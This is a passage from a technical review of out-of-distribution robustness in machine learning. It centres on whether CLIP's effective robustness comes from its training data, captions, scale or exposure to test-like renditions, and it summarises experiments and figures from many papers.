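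Removing training examples at random makes $\theta$ a worse match for $\mu$, which lowers both accuracies together. Data from a different source can contain information about $\Delta$, and then the last term need not be small. Fang and colleagues accordingly rule out the number of images as the cause of CLIP's effective robustness. The subset experiments support this only for datasets no larger than the originals. Taori and colleagues allow that size might start to matter once ID accuracy is close to its ceiling.

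### Where the line fails

In the derivation, the inputs spread equally in all directions, before and after the shift. Real images don't, and ordinary pixel noise changes the shape of their spread. Miller and colleagues tested whether this matters by adding two kinds of noise to CIFAR-10. The line fitted poorly with ordinary Gaussian noise ($R^2=0.44$) but well with noise whose spread had the same shape as the images' ($R^2=0.93$).

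The worst failure they found was in detecting tumours in tissue samples, where the shifted set came from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. On ImageNet-A, the results follow a bent line instead of scattering, because its makers selected pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so a single straight line would be a bad baseline.

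Sometimes the line slopes downwards. If a model relies on a shortcut that works in the reference data but misleads in the shifted data, learning the shortcut better raises accuracy on the reference data and lowers it on the shifted data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) documents such cases. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant input features can be enough to reverse the correlation. Effective robustness is therefore meaningful only where the baseline models follow a common trend. Shortcuts also undermine a method that predicts OOD accuracy without labels from how often pairs of models agree. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) warns that this method would systematically overestimate accuracy when the data contain spurious correlations.

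### Pretrained models that stay on the line

Pretraining on other data doesn't always raise a model above the line. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned models pretrained on ImageNet. On satellite images, these models were more accurate than models trained from scratch, both ID and OOD, but stayed on the same line. On wildlife photographs, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's varied camera angles helped with photographs from new wildlife cameras but were of little use for satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

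*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, July 2026) tests nine foundation models built for another kind of data, tables. Such a model trains on many tables, real or artificial. It then uses in-context learning to predict the labels of rows in a new table from other rows that are already labelled. The models had to predict who repays a home loan, which children have high levels of lead in their blood, and who votes. The shifted data had a different share of repayers in the loan task and a different level of household poverty in the lead task, and came from the southern United States in the voting task.

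Performance was measured by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Scores fell by between 0.003 and 0.060 from in-distribution (ID) to out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Models with higher ID scores tended to have higher OOD scores, and none was consistently above or below this trend. Models trained on real tables had the best OOD scores, but on average their scores fell slightly more than those of models trained on artificial tables.

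This suggests that tabular foundation models stay on the line, but the evidence is fairly thin. Loza and colleagues compared the models with a diagonal marking equal ID and OOD scores rather than a fitted baseline, so they didn't measure effective robustness. Two of the nine models needed too much compute to run on the voting data. On the loan data, the two versions of the TabICL model had the highest OOD scores despite middling ID scores. That could be a real exception or noise, since the loan data's ID test set had only 278 rows.

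### The choice of reference

Effective robustness depends on which dataset counts as in-distribution (ID). The choice is obvious for a classifier trained on ImageNet, but not for CLIP. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice matters in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models they trained on YFCC-15M, a public set of about 15 million captioned pictures. For a second ID test set, they held out some YFCC pictures and labelled them automatically by looking for ImageNet class names in the captions.

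With ImageNet as the reference, the CLIP models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line on ImageNetV2. With YFCC as the reference, CLIP's advantage disappeared, and the ImageNet models were mostly above the CLIP models. Each group does relatively badly on the reference it did not train on, so the line gives it a low expected OOD accuracy, and its actual accuracy looks high by comparison.

Shi and colleagues proposed to control for both references at once. If $x$ is a model's accuracy on the first and $y$ its accuracy on the second, the baseline becomes

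$$\beta(x,y)=\mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b\big)$$

which is a plane instead of a line. Averaged over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and ObjectNet, the effective robustness of the YFCC models fell from 2.6 points to 0.8. For CLIP models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned web pictures, it fell from 6.0 points to zero. The plane also fitted much better. In the comparison with LAION models on ImageNet-R, $R^2$ rose from 0.22 to 0.98. Larger public CLIP models trained on LAION, which had played no part in the fit, dropped from 22.6 points to 1.3 on average, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

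This is a serious objection to treating effective robustness as a property of CLIP's training method. Even so, of two models with equal ImageNet accuracy, the CLIP model usually recognises drawings better. The two-reference baseline may also remove some of the robustness it is meant to measure. Shi and colleagues assume that the two reference sets are closer to each other than to the OOD sets. But if the web pictures include drawings, the baseline partly uses accuracy on drawings to predict accuracy on drawings. Using the method also requires knowing the training data, so it can't be applied directly to OpenAI's original CLIP models, whose data are private.

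Because of this result, *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) explicitly limits its claims to shifts away from ImageNet. It reports effective robustness and a simpler measure, the share of a model's ImageNet accuracy that it keeps on the shifted sets. In the worked example, CLIP keeps 92% and the ordinary model 84%. Both measures rank zero-shot CLIP models first, but both use ImageNet as the reference, so their agreement doesn't answer the objection.

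### Other strengths and kinds of shift

A test set usually covers one strength of a shift, and models can rank differently at another. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added ten levels of noise to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained models on the clean images and the mildest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods designed to improve generalisation. The models that did best at level 4 lost over 10% at level 5. With a small network, the CAD method scored slightly higher than Mixup at level 4 (94.1% against 93.2%) but much lower at level 6 (58.6% against 69.2%). Larger networks helped but didn't remove the problem, and an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 97.4% at level 4 to 54.8% at level 6. CLIP models adapted well to new tasks, but a mild shift of a kind rare in their pretraining hurt them disproportionately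 compared with models trained from scratch.

Results also fail to carry over between kinds of shift. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (December 2025), Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used up to 128 examples from one of two datasets, SNLI or MNLI, and tested the models on seven others. After fine-tuning on SNLI, the largest models of the two families had similar ID accuracy but very different OOD results:

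| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT looks far more robust than OLMo2 on SciTail, which comes from science questions. On PAWS, where sentences can share nearly all their words and still differ in meaning, OPT does no better than guessing, which would score 50%, and OLMo2 is 20 points ahead.

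Boglioni and colleagues then asked whether a model that does unexpectedly well on one test set also does unexpectedly well on another. They saved versions of each model during fine-tuning and fitted a curve that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. For each version $t$ and test set $d$ they computed the remainder

$$e_t^{d}=s_t^{d}-f^{d}\big(s_t^{\text{ID}}\big)$$

where $s$ is an accuracy and $f^d$ the fitted curve. This is the same idea as effective robustness, applied to successive versions of one model. They then correlated the remainders from each pair of test sets. Some pairs had a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and neither larger models nor a different training set produced a consistent pattern. The study covers a single language task, and Boglioni and colleagues couldn't establish whether the models had met some of the test data in pretraining.

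## Why CLIP is robust: training data, language supervision and scale

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in its data, captions, loss and the way people use it, and any of these could explain its effective robustness. Radford and colleagues measured the advantage on seven natural shifts: ImageNetV2, ImageNet Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and two sets of video frames, YouTube-BB and ImageNet-Vid. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* reports the accuracies below, which compare a network trained on ImageNet's labels with the similarly designed image encoder of a zero-shot CLIP model.

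| Test set | ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet | Zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 62.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 68.0% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 44.2% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 25.2% | 41.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 29.4% |
| YouTube-BB | 53.1% | 61.8% |
| ImageNet-Vid | 62.8% | 71.3% |

CLIP is 14 points behind on ImageNet but ahead on six of the seven shifted sets. The exception is ImageNetV2, which was collected the same way as ImageNet. The difference on ImageNet-A probably exaggerates CLIP's advantage, since its pictures were chosen because a similar ImageNet model gets them wrong. Across all seven sets, CLIP shrinks the gap between ImageNet and shifted accuracy by up to 75%, so where an ordinary model loses 40 points, CLIP might lose only 10.

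Zero-shot use brought a further gain because the user can write new class names for each dataset. YouTube-BB, for example, has a class "person", which ImageNet lacks, so researchers scoring an ImageNet model count the predictions "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as "person". With CLIP, they can use "person" itself as the class name. Using each dataset's own class names raised average effective robustness by 5 percentage points, mostly through large gains on a few datasets whose classes match ImageNet's poorly. Accuracy also rose by 2.3 points on ObjectNet, even though its classes overlap closely with ImageNet's.

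Radford and colleagues reasoned that a model not trained on ImageNet can't exploit patterns found only in that dataset, although it can exploit any patterns that its own training data share with the test data. Adapting CLIP to ImageNet does remove most of its robustness advantage. But they acknowledged that CLIP's large and varied training data, or its use of captions, could also explain the advantage.

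### Five possible causes

In 2022, Fang and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes of CLIP's robustness. Radford and colleagues had already found that model architecture and size made no difference to effective robustness. The remaining candidates were the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and the contrastive loss.

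Fang and colleagues used the earlier experiments with random subsets to rule out training set size as an explanation for CLIP's robustness, and designed new experiments to test the other four possible explanations.

To isolate the effect of language in training, Fang and colleagues needed one set of pictures with both captions and class labels. They built it from ImageNet, because the people who uploaded its Flickr pictures had written titles, descriptions and tags for them. They recovered this text for 463,622 pictures, a little over a third of the ImageNet training set, and called the result ImageNet-Captions. The text contains the name of the picture's class in 94% of cases, but much of it doesn't describe the picture. One picture of a payphone, for example, is titled "A Phone Call at Night".

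They then trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the images and their text, and an ordinary classifier with the same encoder on the images and their labels. CLIP reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the classifier 48.7%. On most of the natural shifts, both kinds of model followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP models. Training on text instead of labels therefore added no effective robustness when the images were the same. Replacing the text with a template such as "A photo of a payphone" raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy to 50.5% but also added no effective robustness.

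Half a million captions might be too few to learn much about language, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on 400 million image-text pairs. They trained the image encoder from scratch, keeping the text encoder fixed in one version and training it further in another. Both versions were more accurate than before, but neither gained effective robustness.

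Figures from *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) suggest that the choice of training pictures makes a large difference to robustness even in models with low accuracy. A ResNet trained on part of ImageNet scored 36.7% on ImageNet and kept 27% of that accuracy, on average, under natural shifts. A CLIP model trained on 12 million captioned web pictures scored 36.0% and kept 72%. Crabbé and colleagues likewise find that CLIP models trained on several web collections are robust to shifts away from ImageNet, but that those trained on ImageNet-Captions are not.

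### Web pictures without a language model

In the second experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the web pictures but removed most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, whose pictures also come from Flickr, because a CLIP model trained on it has effective robustness relative to ImageNet. They started from an image encoder trained with SimCLR, which uses no text. SimCLR makes two altered versions of each picture, for instance by cropping it differently, and trains the encoder to give both versions similar vectors while keeping the vectors of different pictures apart.

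They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes to get labels. If a caption contained exactly one class name, the picture got that label. A photograph captioned "across the ruins of Muchelney church", for example, was labelled "church". They discarded pictures whose captions named no class or more than one, which left 1.7 million, or 11% of the collection. They fine-tuned the encoder on these pictures as an ordinary classifier.

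| Trained on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then classification | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The classifier had no text encoder and used about a ninth of the captions, but it came within about 2 points of CLIP on ImageNet and 1 point on the shifted sets, and its effective robustness was similar. The experiment shows that a model can get CLIP's robustness from these pictures without learning to represent sentences, although language still played a part because the labels came from words that people had written.

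### Prompts and the contrastive loss

To study how language at test time affects robustness, Fang and colleagues evaluated one trained CLIP model with over a hundred variations of its prompts. They used the original templates, no templates, or random words around the class name. They also varied the source of the class names, the number of synonyms and the number of templates. Accuracy changed a lot. Some variations gave higher effective robustness, but only because they made ImageNet accuracy much lower.

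Suppose, for example, that an ordinary model scores 75% on ImageNet and 63% on ImageNetV2, exactly on the line that Recht and colleagues fitted. If a program replaces a fifth of the model's answers with random guesses, its scores fall to about 60% and 50%. The line predicts only 46% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 60% on ImageNet, so the damaged model seems to have gained 4 points of effective robustness. Fang and colleagues found that bad prompts had much the same effect as these random guesses.

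This result need not contradict the 5 points that Radford and colleagues gained from class names, because they changed the list of classes to suit each dataset. Fang and colleagues kept the classes and changed the wording, and they left out the two video datasets, whose classes fit ImageNet's worst.

To test whether the loss explains CLIP's robustness, they examined models pretrained on ImageNet pictures with SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV. None had more than slight effective robustness. These methods compare pictures with pictures, whereas CLIP compares pictures with text, so this test alone is weak evidence about CLIP's loss. The ImageNet-Captions experiment provides more direct evidence, because it applied CLIP's own loss to ImageNet pictures and also produced no robustness.

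Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its training distribution and that the other factors play "a small or non-existent role". Language has only an indirect effect. Captions can describe anything, so developers can train on very varied pictures without first agreeing on a list of classes and labelling every picture. This variety makes the model robust.

The experiments support the first half of this explanation better than the second. They show that replacing ImageNet's pictures with YFCC's changes effective robustness, but the two datasets differ in many ways besides variety. Shi and colleagues also object to using ImageNet as the only reference. Their results also point to training data as the main factor, but suggest that training on YFCC's pictures mostly makes a model good at different things.

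### More sources do not add up

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues tested whether variety alone explains CLIP's robustness, in which case combining several web collections should help. They used six sources: Flickr (YFCC), general web pages (LAION and Conceptual Captions), Wikipedia, Reddit and Shutterstock's stock photos. They trained CLIP models with ResNet-50 encoders on 5 to 15 million image-text pairs from each. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet Sketch and Reddit gave the most effective robustness on ObjectNet, while all six followed the same line on ImageNetV2. The Wikipedia data showed that careful curation did not guarantee an advantage.

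Nguyen and colleagues then trained models on a mixture of 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch, where the two sources differ clearly, the mixture's line fell between the lines for the separate sources. As they changed the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one to the other. Training on all 30 million pairs gave about the same line as the even mixture, so the extra data raised accuracy without recovering the robustness of the better source. They got the same intermediate line by training one model on each source and averaging the two models' outputs.

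Adding a source can therefore dilute a better one. A mixture may still make sense for developers who don't know which shift their users will encounter, since it avoids the worst result on each shift. These models were small, though, and much larger ones might combine sources better. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) finds similar results for separate visual factors, such as an object's shape or surface pattern. Models trained on LAION follow different trends from those trained on OpenAI's data, and neither source is always better.

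In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested variety more directly by changing the mixture of styles while keeping the amount of data about the same. They used DomainNet, a labelled collection of photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches. They trained one set of CLIP models on captioned photographs and another on photographs plus every other DomainNet style except the one being tested. With the wider mixture, accuracy on sketches rose from 19.5% to 30.1%. Accuracy on clip art also rose clearly, but the models still failed to recognise doodles.

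The main models used a ResNet-50 as image encoder. The results were consistent when it was replaced with either of two transformers, when the collections of web captions were larger, and when the models were trained with SigLIP's loss. The last result suggests that the account also applies to SigLIP's loss, though the training sets held only about 0.5 to 10 million pictures, far fewer than those of released SigLIP models. When Kempf and colleagues added the styles one at a time, some greatly improved accuracy on the test style and others slightly lowered it.

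Variety in the training data thus helps if it includes something relevant to the test. Nguyen and colleagues mixed sources that were already broad, so each displaced useful pictures from the other, whereas Kempf and colleagues added styles that the photographs lacked. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), changing the ratio of photographs to other images in the training data altered effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch but hardly affected it on sets of ordinary photographs. How much of this robustness comes from generalisation and how much from coverage of the test domains is a separate question.

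### A case for captions

Some evidence suggests that Fang and colleagues underestimated the effect of language. Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on their mixtures. Adding styles made these classifiers more robust too, as Fang and colleagues would expect, but CLIP still consistently outperformed them. Kempf and colleagues suggest that richer captions may be responsible, but the two kinds of model also have different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of captions.

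Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, give a theoretical reason why captions could matter. In a simplified setting, each picture has two features. The core feature $z_c$ stands for the look of the animal and has a mean of $y$, which is 1 for a cow and −1 for, say, a camel. The spurious feature $z_s$ stands for the background and lies close to 1 for grass and −1 for sand. In training, cows nearly always stand on grass and camels on sand, but in the test the background is random. Let $\sigma_c^2$ be the variance of the core feature within a class, and $p$ the share of training pictures in which animal and background match. After contrastive training, the similarity of a picture to the caption for class $y'$ is approximately

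$$s(y')\approx(1+\sigma_c^2)\,y'z_c+(2p-1)\,y'z_s$$

Suppose $\sigma_c=1$ and $p$ is almost 1. The animal then has a weight of 2 and the background a weight of 1. For a cow on sand, $z_s$ is about −1, so the contrastive model predicts "cow" when $2z_c-1$ is positive, that is, when $z_c$ exceeds 0.5. Since $z_c$ is normally distributed around 1 with standard deviation 1, this happens 69% of the time. An ordinary classifier gets at most a third of such pictures right, because it relies on the background, which varies less than the animal. Over all test pictures, the contrastive model scores at least 81% and the classifier at most 67%, while no model could exceed 85%.

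The extra weight $\sigma_c^2$ arises because the contrastive loss also compares a picture of a cow with the captions of other cow pictures. To pick the right caption, the model has to learn how cows differ. This works only if the captions mention those differences. If every caption says just "cow", the extra weight disappears, the two features count equally, and the model does no better than chance on pictures of cows on sand.

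Xue and colleagues describe another benefit of captions that mention more than the main object. Suppose every picture labelled "tree" shows green leaves, while some pictures of wolves have a bare tree in the background. The label "wolf" doesn't train a classifier to recognize the tree. If the caption mentions the tree, a contrastive model can learn from it that trees needn't be green. In their second mathematical model, test accuracy is 100% if captions mention such details more often than a certain threshold, and at most 50% if they mention them less often.

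The theory assumes that the encoders are linear, the loss is simplified and the object varies more than the background. The experiments with real images were also modest, as Xue and colleagues only trained a small three-layer network on top of encoders pretrained by other researchers. Contrastive models had more effective robustness than classifiers, and replacing the captions with bare labels reduced it. But the contrastive models lost less accuracy under the shift because their ID accuracy was lower, and their OOD accuracy was only comparable to that of the classifiers.

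These findings are compatible with the ImageNet-Captions result. Flickr titles and tags often name the object but rarely describe how it looks, so they may not be the kind of caption Xue and colleagues mean. Fang and colleagues showed that captions of ordinary web quality aren't necessary for CLIP's robustness and don't produce it on ImageNet's pictures. They did not test whether detailed descriptions of the same pictures would produce it.

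### What scale adds

Robust models also tend to be large. Feuer and colleagues surveyed more than 200 models and called one robust if it scored at least 75% on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy under natural shifts. Only OpenAI's CLIP with its ViT-L/14 encoder and two similar models from Google, ALIGN and BASIC, qualified. All three had a large image encoder and used contrastive training on pictures and text, with at least 400 million noisily labelled examples and enough training time to reach high accuracy.

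The four properties occurred together, so the survey cannot show which of them caused the robustness. Two of them nearly follow from the definition, because a small or briefly trained model is unlikely to reach 75%. Judging models by the share of accuracy they keep also penalises those that do very well on ImageNet. EfficientNet-L2 scored 88.3% on ImageNet and kept 81% of that accuracy on the shifted sets, while CLIP scored 75.5% and kept 94%. Both therefore averaged about 71% on the shifted sets.

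To study scale directly, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained CLIP models of several sizes on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion pairs from the public LAION data. They also varied training length, from 3 to 34 billion examples, counting repeats. They described the best results at each level of compute by a power law

$$E=\beta C^{\alpha}$$

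where $E$ is the error rate, $C$ the total training compute, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. They fitted the same law to three of OpenAI's models. The shifted error is an average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

| Training data | $\alpha$ on ImageNet | $\alpha$ on shifted sets | ImageNet error left after ten times the compute | Shifted error left |
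|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | −0.11 | −0.13 | 78% | 74% |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | −0.16 | −0.24 | 69% | 58% |

More compute lowered both kinds of error with either dataset. For LAION the two exponents are similar, and Cherti and colleagues conclude that better ImageNet accuracy brings a corresponding improvement on the shifted sets. Eliminating $C$ from the two laws makes the role of the data easier to see:

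$$E_{\text{shifted}}\propto E_{\text{ImageNet}}^{\;\alpha_{\text{shifted}}/\alpha_{\text{ImageNet}}}$$

The exponent is about 1.2 for LAION and 1.5 for OpenAI's data. Halving the ImageNet error would therefore leave about 44% of the shifted error with LAION and 35% with OpenAI's data. Scaling up moves a model along the curve relating these two errors, and the training data help determine that curve.

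The estimate for OpenAI's data is rough because the law was fitted to only three models. Cherti and colleagues suspect that the data cause the difference, since the models had the same encoder designs and nearly the same training methods. The main difference in training was batch size, and varying it changed accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. However, the models trained on LAION improved faster with compute than OpenAI's at finding the right picture for a caption or the right caption for a picture.

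A larger dataset also helped little without longer training. When training covered only 3 or 13 billion examples, moving from 400 million to 2 billion pairs either did not help the two smaller encoders or made them worse. At 34 billion examples, the larger dataset was clearly better. Dataset size, training length and model size therefore have to grow together.

### Where the advantage stops

CLIP's advantage is largely limited to natural shifts. In the survey by Feuer and colleagues, no model kept 90% of its ImageNet accuracy on computer-altered pictures. CLIP with the ViT-L/14 encoder kept 68%, while EfficientNet-L2 kept 82%. Under natural shifts, the same CLIP model kept 94%. Some of the altered pictures are hard for people too.

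*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* also tests CLIP on adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to cause mistakes. Averaged over synthetic shifts and adversarial inputs, CLIP scored 11.8% lower than ImageNet models with the same type of encoder. Part of this gap reflects CLIP's lower accuracy in general, since the CLIP models tested were also 14 to 17 points worse on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Their effective robustness, which accounts for this difference in accuracy, was comparable to that of the ImageNet models, so CLIP lost its usual advantage. The paper suggests that CLIP's pretraining data may have contained few pictures altered in these ways, which would fit the view that CLIP is robust mainly to the kinds of images in its training data.

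Language supervision also creates a weakness. CLIP learns to connect pictures with words, including words inside the pictures. When the name of a wrong class was written onto each picture in the benchmark, CLIP's accuracy was on average 35% lower than that of the ImageNet models, which have not learned to recognize written words.

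## Does CLIP generalise, or has it seen the test domains?

The usual argument that CLIP generalises out of distribution has three premises:

1. A model generalises out of distribution if it does well on kinds of input that its training data did not contain.
2. CLIP does well on sketches, paintings and other renditions, such as those in ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R.
3. CLIP's training data contained hardly any sketches or paintings.

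The definition is reasonable, and CLIP's accuracy on renditions is well documented, but renditions were probably not new to CLIP. Researchers designed ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R to differ from ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs. CLIP was trained on images from the web, which contains many drawings.

OpenAI's training data are private, so most work on this question uses CLIP models trained on the public LAION-400M dataset. Removing near-duplicates leaves about 200 million images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* estimates that at least 7.9% of these are clear renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. That makes about 16 million renditions, which is 12 times the total number of images in ImageNet's training set.

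The premise is therefore false for models trained on LAION, and probably for OpenAI's CLIP too. But the conclusion could still be true, because CLIP might have recognised sketches even if it had never seen any. To find out, researchers have to remove the relevant pictures from the training data and retrain CLIP. Which pictures are relevant depends on the kind of contamination. Sample contamination means the training data include test pictures or near copies of them. Domain contamination means the data include pictures of the same style or kind, such as other pencil sketches, even if none is a copy.

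### Removing the pictures closest to the test

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, dealt with sample contamination. They measured how similar two pictures are by the cosine similarity of their vectors in a CLIP image encoder, which reflects both content and style. If $f$ is the encoder, the similarity of a test picture $t$ to its nearest neighbour in a training set $D$ is

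$$s(t,D)=\max_{x\in D}\,\cos\big(f(t),f(x)\big)$$

About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet Sketch had a near duplicate in LAION-400M, but only 0.04% had one in ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy rose with a sketch's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the training data, from 35% at a similarity of 0.38 to 69% for sketches with a duplicate. This correlation alone doesn't show that the neighbours helped, since sketches without a close neighbour may be unusual ones that are hard to classify anyway.

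Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore deleted the neighbours. For each test picture $t$, they computed its similarity to the closest ImageNet training picture and removed every LAION picture $x$ for which

$$\cos\big(f(t),f(x)\big)>s(t,D_{\text{ImageNet}})$$

The researchers removed every LAION picture that was more similar to a test picture than the closest ImageNet picture was. For example, if the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a violin had a similarity of 0.6, they removed every LAION picture with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch. They also added ImageNet's own pictures to LAION, so that both training sets were equally close to the test pictures. Then they trained CLIP from scratch.

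| Training data | Pictures removed | ImageNet | ImageNet Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION plus ImageNet | None | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Pruned for ImageNet Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Pruned for six test sets at once | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

An ordinary ImageNet model with 68% accuracy on ImageNet would score about 14% on ImageNet Sketch. CLIP still scored 44.8% after near copies of the test pictures were removed from its training data. Removing them cut CLIP's lead over the accuracy expected of an ordinary ImageNet model by only about 5 of roughly 36 points, so near copies explain little of CLIP's robustness.

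However, the pruning left most drawings in the training data. If the test set contained a sketch of a dog, the pruning removed very similar sketches of dogs, but sketches of other animals and of furniture could remain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this and did not claim to have measured CLIP's true OOD performance. To remove a whole domain, they would need a very accurate classifier and would have to decide where the domain ends, for instance whether a tattoo counts as a sketch.

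### Removing the whole domain

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, a follow-up by largely the same group, took on that task and found that more than 11 million pictures, at least 6.4% of the most heavily pruned dataset of 2023, were still renditions.

To build a classifier, one author labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures and 1,000 pictures from each of 12 test sets as natural, rendition or ambiguous, based mainly on texture. Pictures with fine texture counted as natural, even if they had a watermark or a fake background, and pictures with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. Collages and tattoos on a clearly visible arm counted as ambiguous. Two colleagues later relabelled 3,000 of the pictures, and the majority vote matched the original label in 93% of cases.

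The researchers then trained several classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and chose one to detect natural pictures and another to detect renditions. They set each classifier's threshold so that 98% of the validation pictures it accepted belonged to the right class. Because the thresholds were so strict, the first classifier found only 41% of the natural validation pictures, and the second found only 35% of the renditions. From the 200 million LAION pictures, the classifiers selected 57 million for LAION-Natural and 16 million for LAION-Rendition. Almost two thirds of the collection went into neither dataset.

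The test sets also needed cleaning. Of the 1,000 labelled ImageNet-R pictures, 22 were natural and 119 ambiguous, so part of a model's score on this test set is accuracy on photographs. The researchers used the same classifiers to keep only the clear cases. They then trained CLIP models of identical design on different sets of 57 million pictures.

| Training data | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
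|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million pictures replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million pictures replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

The figures are averages over five cleaned sets of photographs and seven of renditions. CLIP trained without renditions was slightly more accurate on photographs than the model trained on the random sample, but less than half as accurate on renditions.

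The random sample also contained many ambiguous pictures, which LAION-Natural lacks, so that comparison alone can't separate the effect of renditions from the effect of ambiguous pictures. The last two rows of the table isolate the effect of renditions, because the researchers added only clear renditions there. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions lowered scores on the natural test sets by less than 1 point and raised scores on renditions by 23 points.

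The same division appeared in effective robustness. Removing renditions from the training data brought CLIP much closer to ImageNet models on ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, but made little difference on sets of ordinary photographs. Renditions in the training data therefore explain much of CLIP's robustness to drawings and paintings, but not its robustness to new kinds of photographs. The latter may also come from coverage, since the web has more unusual viewpoints and backgrounds than ImageNet, but this experiment didn't test that.

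### Would more photographs be enough?

CLIP might learn to recognise drawings from photographs alone if it had enough of them. To check, the researchers repeated the comparison with 4, 16, 30 and 45 million pictures. For each size and test set they computed

$$r=\frac{\text{accuracy after training on natural pictures only}}{\text{accuracy after training on an equal-sized random sample of LAION}}$$

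On most of the rendition sets, $r$ stayed at about 0.4 as the training data grew from 4 to 57 million pictures. It should have approached 1 if photographs gradually made up for the missing drawings. On the natural sets, $r$ was around or above 1.

More photographs can improve accuracy on drawings even if the ratio stays constant. In an invented example, the model trained on everything improves from 20% to 40% on drawings, and the model trained only on photographs improves from 8% to 16%. The second model doubles its accuracy without training on drawings, but its accuracy is still 40% of the first model's.

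The researchers expect the result to hold for larger datasets. This is plausible because making the dataset fourteen times larger caused no visible change, but OpenAI's dataset was seven times larger still. They also did not control which objects appear in each dataset, and people probably draw different things than they photograph. But missing objects can hardly explain a loss of more than half, because accuracy on photographs did not fall.

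### The generalisation that remains

An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance, since each test set has at least 200 classes and random guessing would score at most 0.5%. Some of this accuracy may come from renditions that the classifier missed. If the classifier's 98% precision holds for the whole collection, about a million pictures in LAION-Natural are not clean photographs. These are unlikely to account for all of the accuracy above chance.

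A further experiment in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* trained CLIP models on fixed sets of photographs, with drawings and other renditions added in steps. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so photographs evidently teach features that also help with renditions. They are an inefficient substitute, though, because training on a few renditions gave higher accuracy on renditions than training on a much larger number of photographs.

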